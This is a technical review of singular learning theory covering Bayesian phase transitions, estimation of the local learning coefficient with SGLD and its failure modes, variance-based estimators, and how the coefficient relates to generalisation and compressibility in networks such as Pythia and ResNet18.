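These odds use population losses in place of the empirical losses in the formula. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) often makes the same substitution, but its effect is not negligible. If $B$ fits the true distribution exactly, an average gap of 0.01 means that the difference between the two solutions' losses on a single example has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Over 19,800 examples, this produces chance differences of around 20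 in the log odds, enough to move the switch by about 2,200 examples in either direction. The switch is still quick for a given data set, but it will happen at noticeably different sample sizes for different data sets.

A small coefficient gap also makes the switch much more gradual. Chen and colleagues study a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Two of its solutions differ by 0.02055 in loss and by 1.5 in $\lambda$. Including a constant term, they calculate a critical sample size of 601. At sample sizes 10% above or below this, the odds between the two solutions are only about three to one.

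### The singular learning process

When there are many regions, the posterior concentrates at each $n$ in the region with the lowest free energy. The succession of regions as $n$ grows is called the singular learning process. *Phase Transition in Machine Learning*, a short explanatory web page, attributes the regions to smaller models contained in a large one, such as those that remain when some units are idle or duplicated. Smaller models fit less well but have more volume around them in parameter space, so they dominate the posterior first.

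Some intermediate solutions never dominate the posterior. If the example also includes a region $M$ whose loss is 0.008 lower than $A$'s and whose $\lambda$ is only 5 higher, the posterior moves to $M$ at about 5,370 examples and to $B$ at about 85,100. The second switch comes so late because it lowers the loss by only a further 0.002 while raising $\lambda$ by a further 15. If $M$'s loss were instead only 0.002 lower than $A$'s and its $\lambda$ 15 higher, $M$ would never dominate. Each successive switch must reduce the loss by less per unit increase in $\lambda$ than the one before. Chen and colleagues derive this condition for any sequence of switches with equal constant terms.

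The standard prediction is that loss falls while $\lambda$ rises. If the constants are equal, a region with both lower loss and lower $\lambda$ has higher posterior probability at every sample size, so the posterior never switches to it from the other region. When two regions have the same loss, the posterior favors the one with lower $\lambda$, by odds that grow as $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ differs by $\tfrac12$, the odds are 100 to 1 at 10,000 examples.

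In the standard transition, the loss goes down and the local learning coefficient goes up as the sample grows. A higher coefficient means less degeneracy, so the neighbourhoods become less degenerate. The terminology can be confusing because Hoogland and colleagues, directly after explaining these changes, describe the process as a series of transitions between "increasingly degenerate" neighbourhoods.

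Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, contrast regular models, whose posterior is a Gaussian that narrows steadily around one solution, with singular models, whose posterior has two separate peaks during a switch. They derive from this that the influence of one training example on the loss for another can peak or change sign around the switch. Several local minima alone would not produce the trade-off, because if all of them had $\lambda=d/2$, the $\log n$ terms would cancel and the best-fitting region would dominate the posterior as soon as its advantage in fit exceeded the difference in the constants.

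Watanabe's 2024 review describes these jumps as a problem for AI alignment because they make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong. He adds that the region with the lowest free energy does not necessarily predict new data best.

### The constants can matter a great deal

The worked example left out the multiplicity term and the remainder $R_n$. At $n=19{,}785$, $\log\log n$ is 2.3, so an extra unit of multiplicity hardly matters beside a volume term of 198. The remainder could matter more, because "bounded" means only that it doesn't grow with $n$, and it can still be large.

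In the autoencoder calculation, Chen and colleagues take the constants from the prior, a standard Gaussian, which adds half the squared length of the weight vector to the free energy. This term differs by about 2.75 between the two solutions. Without that difference, the critical size would be about 445 instead of 601.

The same prior could have a far larger effect in a large network. If three million weights have a root-mean-square size of 0.10 in region $A$ and 0.11 in region $B$, the prior adds 3,150 to $B$'s disadvantage, and the switch in the worked example moves from 19,800 to about 340,000 examples. If $B$ has the smaller weights, the posterior favors $B$ from the start and no switch occurs. Constants can also reverse the usual direction, so that the posterior moves to a *more* degenerate region. For example, if two regions have equal loss and the one with the lower $\lambda$ starts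 10 behind because of its constants, a gap of 2 in $\lambda$ makes up the difference at $n=e^5$, or about 148.

A prior that is zero at singular points can change $\lambda$. Both of Watanabe's reviews give the example of Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in classical Bayesian statistics. Under this prior, $\lambda$ is at least $d/2$, so singular regions lose their advantage.

The formula also doesn't identify the regions, so someone has to find the minima and work out the loss and coefficient of each. It describes the posterior at each sample size, but not how an algorithm would get from one region to the next or how long that would take. Two regions can exchange dominance even if they are far apart and separated by a high barrier that an optimiser might never cross.

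### Does transformer training meet the assumptions?

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) lists the conditions under which the formula holds. Transformers satisfy some of them, but it is doubtful whether they satisfy others.

Softmax attention and smooth activation functions are analytic in the weights, so many transformers meet the requirement that the loss be analytic. The ReLU function is not analytic because it has a corner at zero, but averaging over the data sometimes smooths the corner away. In Chen and colleagues' ReLU autoencoder, the population loss is analytic at many of the relevant solutions but not at the square-shaped ones.

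The theorem assumes that the parameter set is compact (closed and bounded), with a minimum of the loss in its interior. Ordinary training imposes no bounds, but any finite run fits inside a large enough box, so this assumption is harmless unless the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. The theorem also requires a prior on this set, which SGD doesn't have. SGD's random starting point and any penalty on large weights play only loosely similar roles.

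The theory assumes that each example is drawn independently from one distribution. Text meets this assumption only approximately, because passages from the same document are related and large collections contain duplicates.

The loss must be a log-likelihood loss, meaning minus the logarithm of a probability that the model assigns to the data. Hoogland and colleagues point out that their loss isn't strictly of this form, because it adds up predictions made from overlapping beginnings of the same text. They also tried a loss that is, and their estimates of the coefficient changed little. For a language model, the problem is mostly how to count examples. The token losses in a passage add up to minus the log probability of the rest of the passage given its first token, so one can treat the passage as a single example. The sample size $n$ then counts passages instead of tokens, and the loss gap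 becomes a gap per passage.

**A true distribution within reach, or a variance condition.** The simplest versions of the theorem assume that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. It is hard to believe this of any transformer trained on natural text. Watanabe's weaker requirement concerns the difference $f$ between a parameter's loss on one example and the best parameter's loss on the same example. Near the minimum, there must be a constant $C$ such that

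$$\mathbb{E}[f^2]\le C\,\mathbb{E}[f].$$

So as the average loss approaches its minimum, the losses on individual examples must approach their values at the minimum too. The condition holds if the model can represent the truth or is regular at the best fit, but it can fail otherwise.

For example, suppose two parameter settings share the lowest average loss, but one is better at predicting computer code and the other at predicting prose. For this pair, $f$ averages to zero but $f^2$ does not. Their total losses on $n$ examples therefore differ by a random amount of order $\sqrt n$, which eventually outgrows $\lambda\log n$. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) analyses such cases. Random variation in the data determines which of the equally good distributions the posterior favours, and that distribution's coefficient determines the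 logarithmic term.

This condition is especially important for the theory of stages because, in the standard switch, the earlier region has the higher loss and so cannot contain the true distribution, even if the full model does. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the formula for agents that learn from rewards. It replaces loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The paper's assumptions imply the variance condition at every global minimum, but the condition must be verified separately at a degenerate local minimum with higher regret. A version that uses the exact regret instead of a sampled estimate doesn't need the condition.

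Graziani checks all the hypotheses for simpler models, networks with polynomial activations and Gaussian noise, assuming the network can represent the true function. Checking them directly for a transformer would require knowledge of its minima that nobody has.

**Large $n$.** The formula describes a limit, but a switch happens at a finite sample size. Chen and colleagues call this a "fundamental tension" and treat the formula's accuracy at a given $n$ as an empirical question. Watanabe writes in a 2024 review that for a deep network, even a huge sample is far from infinite. The posterior depends on the volume of parameters whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum, so the volume law must already be accurate at that tolerance. In the earlier example $10^{-6}w^2+w^4$, the true exponent of $\tfrac12$ describes the posterior only once $n$ reaches around $10^{12}$. At ordinary sample sizes,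 the posterior behaves as if $\lambda$ were $\tfrac14$.

### Samples are not training steps

Even if transformers met every condition, the theorem would still vary the sample size $n$, while a training curve varies the number of steps.

Elliott and colleagues match SGD steps to the Bayesian sample size $n$ by counting examples. After $S$ steps with batches of $B$ examples, $BS$ examples have influenced the parameters, so they set $n=BS$. This is natural when every batch is new, but the posterior at $n$ fully reflects all the examples at once, whereas SGD has made only a small adjustment for each batch. The correspondence does not hold when training reuses its data. In one set of SGD runs, Chen and colleagues passed the same 1,000 examples through the autoencoder 4,500 times, and the network moved between solutions even though $n$ never changed.

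The numbers don't match in language models either. In the second stage of Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, the loss fell by 1.22 nats and the estimated coefficient rose by 22.5. Putting these figures into the formula for the critical sample size gives about 80 examples, but the stage lasted 5,600 training steps. The calculation is crude, because it ignores the constants, treats the estimate as the true $\lambda$ and uses the formula at a tiny $n$. Still, it shows that the Bayesian formula doesn't directly give step numbers.

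*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching training steps to sample sizes by treating the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a separate Bayesian model, with a Gaussian prior that keeps the parameters close to the checkpoint. Researchers can then measure the geometry at any step, but they can no longer use the theorem to predict when the next transition should come.

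## Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

A Gaussian prior around a checkpoint also makes it possible to estimate the learning coefficient there. Nobody can find Hironaka's coordinates for a transformer, but it is easy to change the weights at random, favouring settings with low loss, and measure the average rise in loss. In a degenerate region many of these changes do not raise the loss, so the average rise is small. Lau and colleagues used this idea to build an estimator that needs little more than the network's training code.

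### From an average loss to a coefficient

The estimator uses a posterior centred on the checkpoint $w^*$:

$$p(w)\;\propto\;\exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big\}.$$

The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how firmly the prior holds the weights near $w^*$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ rescales the sample size, so $\beta=\tfrac12$ gives the data half their usual influence. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over this posterior, the estimated learning coefficient is

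$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The factor $n\beta$ comes from the volume law. If we ignore the prior and the sampling noise, and the volume of parameters with excess loss below $u$ is $cu^\lambda$, then the posterior density of the excess loss is proportional to $u^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta u}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the mean excess loss by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

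At $\beta=1$, the random differences between $L_n$ and $L$ affect the average about as much as the geometry does. A smaller $\beta$ spreads the posterior over higher losses, where those differences matter less. Lau and colleagues set $\beta=1/\log n$, the value Watanabe derived in 2012 for estimating free energy from a single average. For a million examples, this makes $n\beta$ about 72,400. The remaining random error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

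Watanabe's theorem concerns a region with a sharp boundary, but the Gaussian prior has none. Lau and colleagues argue that the average recovers the coefficient of $\log n$ in the free energy of the softly localised posterior. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC for suitable $\gamma$, but this has not been proved.

### The sampler

No formula gives the posterior average for a real network, so the method approximates it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

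1. Start at the checkpoint, $w=w^*$.
2. Draw a random batch of $m$ examples and record its loss $L_m(w)$.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss and move the weights by
$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big)+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\eta I).$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times. The resulting sequence of weights is called a chain.
5. Discard the early part of the chain, average the remaining losses, subtract $L_n(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.
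6. Run more chains from the same checkpoint with fresh noise, and average their results.

The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise $\xi$ keeps them moving. The step size $\eta$ scales the first two terms and the variance of the noise.

Without the minus sign in front of the bracket, the update would drive the weights up the loss and away from the checkpoint. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) omit the sign, evidently through a misprint, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a retitled version of their transformer paper. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) include it in *From Global to Local*.

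Each SGLD step takes about as much compute as a step of SGD. More exact samplers use the whole dataset at every step and reject some moves to correct numerical errors. Lau and colleagues got similar estimates from SGLD and one of these samplers on a small ReLU network, using between 100 and 100,000 examples. Estimating the coefficient throughout training still takes a lot of compute. Hoogland and colleagues spent about 200 GPU hours on the checkpoints of their two-layer language model, while Lau and colleagues trained a model of the same kind and measured only its last checkpoint in about half an hour.

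### How chains fail

A plot of the running estimate against the number of steps reveals most problems. Hoogland and colleagues show three patterns:

- **Divergence.** The gradient term is too large, so the weights overshoot and the estimate explodes. The remedy is a smaller $\eta$ or a smaller $n\beta$.
- **No convergence.** The step size is too small, and the estimate is still climbing when the chain ends. The result is too low, because every chain starts at the checkpoint, where the excess loss is zero.
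- **Escape.** The pull is too weak, and the chain finds a region with lower loss than the checkpoint. The estimate then falls and may become negative.

Discarding the early steps, called burn-in, reduces the bias from the starting point. In their main tests, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain. They warn that the loss must have levelled off by then, since even a slow upward slope can mean the coefficient is seriously underestimated. They also recommend computing how often an exact sampler would accept the proposed moves, and aiming for 90 to 95%. A lower rate means the step size is too large, although they mistakenly say to increase it.

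A stronger pull prevents escapes, but if $\gamma$ is too large, the samples mostly reflect the prior rather than the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* calls this localising term "ad-hoc". It instead measures volume directly from a small number of samples, which avoids both the term and the wait for a chain to settle.

Hoogland and colleagues also use a nonstandard $\beta$. A large $n\beta$ requires a step size so small that the gradient term dominates the injected noise, and the sampler then needs larger batches and longer chains. They therefore set $n\beta$ to $m/\log m$ instead of $n/\log n$, where $m$ is the batch size. For their language model, $m$ is 100, so $n\beta$ is about 21.7.

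### What finite settings do to the estimate

A quadratic loss shows what these choices change. Suppose that the loss rises by $\tfrac12\mu_ix_i^2$ along direction $i$, where $\mu_i$ is the curvature and $x_i$ is the distance from the checkpoint. The localised posterior for $x_i$ is a Gaussian with variance $1/(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)$. Averaging the loss and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i},\qquad s=\frac{n\beta}{\gamma}.$$

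A direction contributes nearly $\tfrac12$ if its curvature is well above $1/s$, and almost nothing if its curvature is well below it. The table applies the formula to four directions with curvatures 100, 1, 0.001 and 0. Three of these directions have nonzero curvature, so the true $\lambda$ is 1.5.

| $s$ | $\mu=100$ | $\mu=1$ | $\mu=0.001$ | $\mu=0$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.217 | 0.478 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.57 |
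| 10 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0 | 1.50 |

These figures assume a perfect sampler, so the shortfall in the first three rows comes entirely from the settings. The first row uses the settings from Hoogland and colleagues' language model, $n\beta=21.7$ and $\gamma=100$. At those settings, a direction contributes at least half of its full value only if its curvature is about 4.6 or higher.

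Raising $s$ takes more computation, because the steepest direction limits the step size $\eta$ and the shallowest curved direction then determines how long the chain has to be. In the last row, where $\gamma=1$ and $n\beta=100{,}000$, the chain becomes unstable along the steepest direction once $\eta$ exceeds about $4\times10^{-7}$. At a tenth of that limit, the chain needs roughly 250,000 steps to spread out along the direction with curvature 0.001.

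In practice, the chain's length may limit how far it moves more than $\gamma$ does. For their largest networks, Lau and colleagues took 50,000 steps with $\eta=2\times10^{-8}$ and $\gamma=1$. Over that many steps, the injected noise alone would move a weight by only about 0.03, whereas the pull from $\gamma$ would let it move by about 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider what determines a chain's effective range central to explaining why these samplers work.

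A finite step size also makes the estimate too high, because the samples spread too widely. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates this effect for the loss $w^2$, whose $\lambda$ is 0.5. At one typical step size, the chain's long-run average gives 0.526, and doubling the step size raises it to 0.556.

Singular points add a further error, which no practical setting removes. The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ also has $\lambda=0.5$, but its multiplicity is 2, so the logarithm in the volume law lowers the estimate. Cai calculates that perfect sampling would give 0.43 with $n\beta=10^4$ and a Gaussian prior of width 2. By Cai's formula, $n\beta$ would have to be about $10^{41}$ for the estimate to come within 0.01 of the true value.

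### Tests against known coefficients

Deep linear networks are the only large networks with known coefficients, so they provide the main test. Lau and colleagues generated 545 of them, in six groups ranging from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed Aoyagi's formula across the whole range, both when the chains started from an exact minimum of the population loss and when they started from weights that SGD had found.

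This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, with some qualifications. Lau and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each size group, and their tuning advice came largely from experience with deep linear networks. Some chains diverged and produced no estimate. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, but each test used a randomly chosen minimum, whose LLC can be higher, as in the two-matrix network with $T=0$. The formula therefore gave only a lower bound on the right answer, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out.

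Their own benchmark removes this uncertainty by constructing minima whose exact LLC is known. Some are the most degenerate minima of networks with up to 100 million parameters. Others are randomly chosen, usually less degenerate minima of networks with about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is too slow for larger networks. They compared plain SGLD with four variants.

Two of the variants, modelled on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, adapt the step size for each weight. They divide it by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradient, so weights with larger gradients get smaller step sizes. This makes it easier to suit both steep and shallow directions. At the most degenerate minima of the larger networks, both adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. They were also better at ranking networks by their true coefficients.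 Plain SGLD could also reach an average error near zero, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs failed.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version of SGLD, partly because it fails conspicuously when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. When they estimated the coefficient for an attention head in a four-layer transformer, the RMSProp version also gave consistent curves over training at different step sizes and plain SGLD did not, though in this case there was no true value to check against.

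At less degenerate minima, SGLD was accurate, but both adaptive samplers gave estimates that were too high, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. At the most degenerate minima of these small networks, SGLD gave estimates that were too low. The bias therefore depends on how degenerate the minimum is. Both errors widen the gap between more and less degenerate points, so if they also occur in other networks, a curve of estimates over training could have the right shape but exaggerate the size of a change.

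Deep linear networks also leave out an important kind of degeneracy. In these networks, $\lambda$ is always half the codimension of the set of minima. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how well the samplers handle flatter losses such as $w^4$, for which $\lambda$ is less than half the codimension.

Theory does not yet explain SGLD's good results either. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the standard convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, typically linear growth. The loss of an $N$-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so two layers are enough to violate this assumption. The proofs also concern exploration of the whole parameter space, and nobody has yet proved a local version.

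### Checkpoints that are not minima

All of these tests started at or near a minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training usually lies on a slope, where $\lambda$ isn't defined. The estimator still returns a number, and Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training if the localisation is strong enough. They call the theoretical explanation an open problem, but raise the possibility that the sampler measures the coefficient of a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a critical point.

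Cai calculates what a slope does by itself. Write $t$ for $n\beta$ and $h^2$ for $1/\gamma$, so that $h$ is the width of the Gaussian prior. Suppose that the loss near the checkpoint is exactly linear, $L(w^*)+g\cdot x$, where $g$ is the gradient and $x$ is the displacement. There is no curvature and no minimum. The localised posterior is then a Gaussian with the same width $h$, but its centre moves downhill to $x=-th^2g$. The average loss falls by $th^2\|g\|^2$, and the estimate is

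$$t\,\big(\mathbb E[L]-L(w^*)\big)=-t^2h^2\|g\|^2.$$

A pure slope therefore gives a negative estimate whose size depends on the settings. With the language-model settings of Hoogland and colleagues, a gradient of length 0.01 contributes only $-0.0005$. With the standard $\beta$ for a million examples and $\gamma=1$, the same gradient would contribute about $-524{,}000$ if the slope continued far enough and the chain ran long enough. Strong localisation and a small $n\beta$ keep the slope term small, which helps explain why mid-training estimates can be stable, but they also suppress the contribution of weakly curved directions.

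The slope term could also mislead anyone looking for stages. As training settles and the gradient shrinks, this negative term moves toward zero and the estimate rises, even if the curvature stays the same. The singular learning process also predicts a rise, so the direction of a change isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

### Using the variance instead

The gamma distribution has variance $\lambda/t^2$, so multiplying the variance of the sampled losses by $t^2$ also estimates $\lambda$. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and proved that it converges to $\lambda$ under the theory's usual conditions. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so the estimator doesn't use the loss at the checkpoint, and there is no need to choose a reference loss when the checkpoint isn't a minimum.

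It has a practical drawback. The sampler measures each loss on a random batch, and while batch noise averages out of a mean, it adds to a variance. The factor $t^2$ then magnifies it. Cai corrects for this by measuring the loss on $N$ separate batches at each of the $M$ weight settings kept from the chain. The spread among batches at a single setting can only be noise, so Cai subtracts it:

$$\hat\lambda_{\text{var}}=t^2\Big(S^2-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{s_j^2}{N}\Big).$$

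Here $S^2$ is the variance of the $M$ average losses, and $s_j^2$ is the variance among the $N$ batch losses at setting $j$. Cai proves that the correction is right on average for any path the chain takes, provided the evaluation batches are not used to update the weights. In a test on the loss $w^2$ with artificial noise, the uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and the corrected variance gave 0.58, compared with an expected value of 0.55 at that step size.

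Cai then trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and measured each throughout training. The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Epoch | Training loss | Mean-based estimate | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected | Share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
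| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

The mean-based estimate was negative until about epoch 8 and had risen by both later dates, but the corrected variance fell by 87% between epochs 1 and 40. The two should agree at a minimum of the loss with ideal settings, so such a large disagreement suggests that at least one of them is measuring something other than $\lambda$.

At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance, enough to change the shape of the variance curve. The uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five runs, whereas the corrected variance reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28 to 39%.

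That turning point is a repeatable feature of the measurement, but it can't yet count as a change in degeneracy or a stage boundary, because the correction removes only the batch noise. On a pure slope the variance-based estimate is still $+t^2h^2\|g\|^2$, the same size as the error in the mean-based estimate but with the opposite sign. The corrected estimate also depends strongly on the width $h$. At epoch 40 it rose from 65 to 840 as Cai increased the width from half to four times its main value. The fall and later rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width, but the late rise remained in only 3 after Cai subtracted the straight-line part of the loss along each path. This subtraction doesn't cleanly separate slope from curvature, because the two parts are strongly correlated.

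### Reading an estimate

According to Cai, the losses recorded along a chain directly describe only the path the chain took. If the chain has run long enough with small enough steps, one may also infer properties of the localised posterior at the chosen $n\beta$ and $\gamma$. One may infer $\lambda$ only if, in addition, the checkpoint is a minimum and $n\beta$ is large enough for the volume law to apply.

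For most trained networks the absolute value is therefore hard to interpret. Lau and colleagues obtained estimates of around 1,000 for an MNIST network with 1.9 million parameters. These varied little over 80 training runs, so the measurement is repeatable, but that doesn't establish that $\lambda$ is near 1,000. With their $\gamma=100$ and standard $\beta$, a direction of curvature 0.018 would contribute only half of its full value. A network could have many shallower directions, which would contribute even less.

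Comparisons are safer if the settings stay fixed, and Lau and colleagues compare their estimates for image classifiers this way. Hoogland and colleagues also reuse the same random noise at every checkpoint. This smooths the curve without changing its shape much, but it can't remove a bias that changes during training. The same weight-space settings also don't always probe equivalent neighbourhoods. Rescaling two layers of a ReLU network doesn't affect $\lambda$, but it changes distances in weight space and therefore which weights the Gaussian prior allows. Lau and colleagues found the same estimate across eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but only after adjusting the sampler by hand to compensate.

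A plateau in the estimated curve means at least that the loss near each checkpoint responded to small perturbations in much the same way over that part of training. Concluding that $\lambda$ itself plateaued also requires evidence that the gradient contributes little to the estimate and that the plateau stays in place when $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ change.

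## Does the coefficient measure how complex a trained network is?

Even an exact value of $\lambda$ would need interpreting. Researchers usually read it as the effective complexity of a solution, and the theory gives two reasons to. In Bayesian prediction, $\lambda$ determines how quickly the error on new data falls as the training set grows. A solution with a smaller $\lambda$ also takes fewer bits to write down.

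### Error on new data

A Bayesian learner predicts the next example by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. The probability it gives to example $n+1$ is therefore $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$, and its loss on that example is $F_{n+1}-F_n$. Now insert the free energy formula and average over data sets. The term $nL_n$ contributes the lowest achievable loss, and the next term contributes

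$$\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n\;\approx\;\frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

So the expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable loss by about $\lambda/n$. The subtraction also requires the average of the remainder $R_n$ to stabilize fast enough, which needs a separate proof. The two-matrix network with a true matrix of rank 2 has eight parameters and $\lambda=2$. After 1,000 examples, its expected excess loss is about 0.002 nats, half that of a regular model with eight parameters.

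The result requires the same conditions as the free energy formula: independent examples, an analytic loss, a compact parameter set, a large sample and the variance condition. It also concerns the average over the whole posterior, whereas SGD returns one parameter setting. For a single setting drawn at random from the posterior, the error depends on $\lambda$ and on a second quantity, the singular fluctuation. For the single best-fitting setting, the excess error also shrinks like $1/n$, but the constant multiplying $1/n$ is the maximum of a random process over the parameter set.

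Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, take a step away from the posterior. They count how many functions it takes to approximate, to within a distance $\tau$, every loss function that parameters near a global minimum can produce. Learning theorists use such counts, called covering numbers, to limit the gap between training error and error on new data. If the model can represent the truth and the loss is analytic, the count is at most

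$$\Big(1+\frac{C}{\tau-\rho}\Big)^{2\lambda}$$

for some constants $C$ and $\rho$ and every $\tau$ above $\rho$. In a regular model the exponent would be the number of parameters. The bound holds however training reached the neighbourhood, but only at resolutions coarser than $\rho$.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a sender transmits a network's weights to a receiver who already knows the architecture, precisely enough that the loss rises by at most $\varepsilon$. In a direction where the loss rises as $\tfrac12\mu x^2$, the error in $x$ must stay below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\mu}$. Halving the spacing between the allowed values takes one more bit, so this direction needs $\tfrac12\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits plus a constant. If the loss rises as $x^4$, the error can be as large as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\tfrac14\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits are enough, and a flat direction needs none. For a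 tolerance of one millionth, and ignoring constants, the quadratic, quartic and flat directions need about 10, 5 and 0 bits.

These directions contribute the fractions $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$ and 0 to $\lambda$. Where directions interact, as at a crossing, one has to count bits by volume instead. Specifying the low-loss region within the ball $B$, whose volume is $V_B$, takes $-\log_2\big(V(\varepsilon)/V_B\big)$ bits. By the volume law, this equals $\lambda\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ plus smaller terms.

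The amount of data determines the best tolerance. If the sender also transmits $n$ examples, encoded with the network's predictions, a loss that is too high by $\varepsilon$ lengthens the message by $n\varepsilon$ nats. The total extra length, $\lambda\log(1/\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon$, is smallest at $\varepsilon=\lambda/n$, and its leading term is then $\lambda\log n$.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a code of this length exists. Their proof assumes independent examples, a finite set of possible outcomes, a true distribution that the model can represent, and a positive lower limit on every probability the model assigns. The code gives shorter codewords to distributions that occupy more of the parameter space. The length of a codeword therefore measures how hard a distribution is to specify *for a receiver that has the network's architecture*.

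### How far language models can be compressed

If a degenerate solution needs less precision, it should also survive cruder storage. Urdshals and colleagues turn this into a formula. Storing every weight on a grid of spacing $h$ places the network in a cell of volume about $h^d$. If that volume may not exceed $V(\varepsilon)$, which is roughly $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the number of bits per weight at the limit is

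$$b^*\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon.$$

The argument is looser than the theorem, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the low-loss region. With two weights and the loss $w_1^2$, the formula gives $\tfrac14\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per weight. But a grid with equal spacing in both directions must be fine enough for $w_1$, which takes $\tfrac12\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per weight.

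The test used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. It covered checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, leaving out later ones because the original training runs appeared to become unstable.

Their main method was quantisation. They clipped each weight to a range from $-a$ to $a$, rounded it to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, and chose $a$ to minimise the loss. Then they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, roughly where the loss curves turned sharply upwards. Checkpoints with higher estimated coefficients needed finer grids. For every model the relation was close to a straight line ($R^2$ of at least 0.98), but the fits covered only a limited range of checkpoints. Other loss thresholds gave curves of similar shape.

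The other methods gave weaker support:

| Method | Relation to the estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| Quantisation with $a$ set to the largest weight | Same direction, but a worse straight-line fit |
| Replacing weight matrices in selected layers by low-rank products | Mostly the expected direction, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Mostly the expected direction |
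| Noise of the same size for every weight | Unclear, probably because the weights change size during training |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues regard the quantisation result as an independent check on coefficient estimates in models whose true $\lambda$ is unknown. It checks only the trend, because the formula predicts far too few bits per weight. The estimates are in the hundreds, and with $\lambda=500$, $d=6.9$ billion and $\varepsilon=0.5$ the formula gives $7\times10^{-8}$ bits per weight, whereas even a choice between two values takes one bit. The formula also leaves out the constant $c$ in the volume law, which could add a fixed number of bits per weight in a large network. Finally, it predicts a straight line when compressibility is measured in bits, the logarithm of the number of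 grid intervals, but their results section describes the number of intervals itself as rising linearly.

A more serious problem is that the estimated coefficient and the fineness of the grid that a model needs both rise during training. Plotting that fineness against the training step gives curves much like those against the coefficient, so any other quantity that grew steadily during training might have fitted well too. Rounding the weights and sampling around them are also both small perturbations, so they would probably agree somewhat even if neither revealed $\lambda$. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the estimates track how much precision a network's weights need. A stronger test would compare networks at the same training step, trained in different ways but measured with the same settings.

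### Training choices and harder problems

Lau and colleagues made a comparison of that kind in their original work on image classifiers. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, changing one training choice at a time. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024, and momentum (the share of the previous update carried into the next) from 0 to 0.9. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all produced lower coefficient estimates and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so training loss could not have distinguished them. An explicit penalty on large weights also lowered the estimate.

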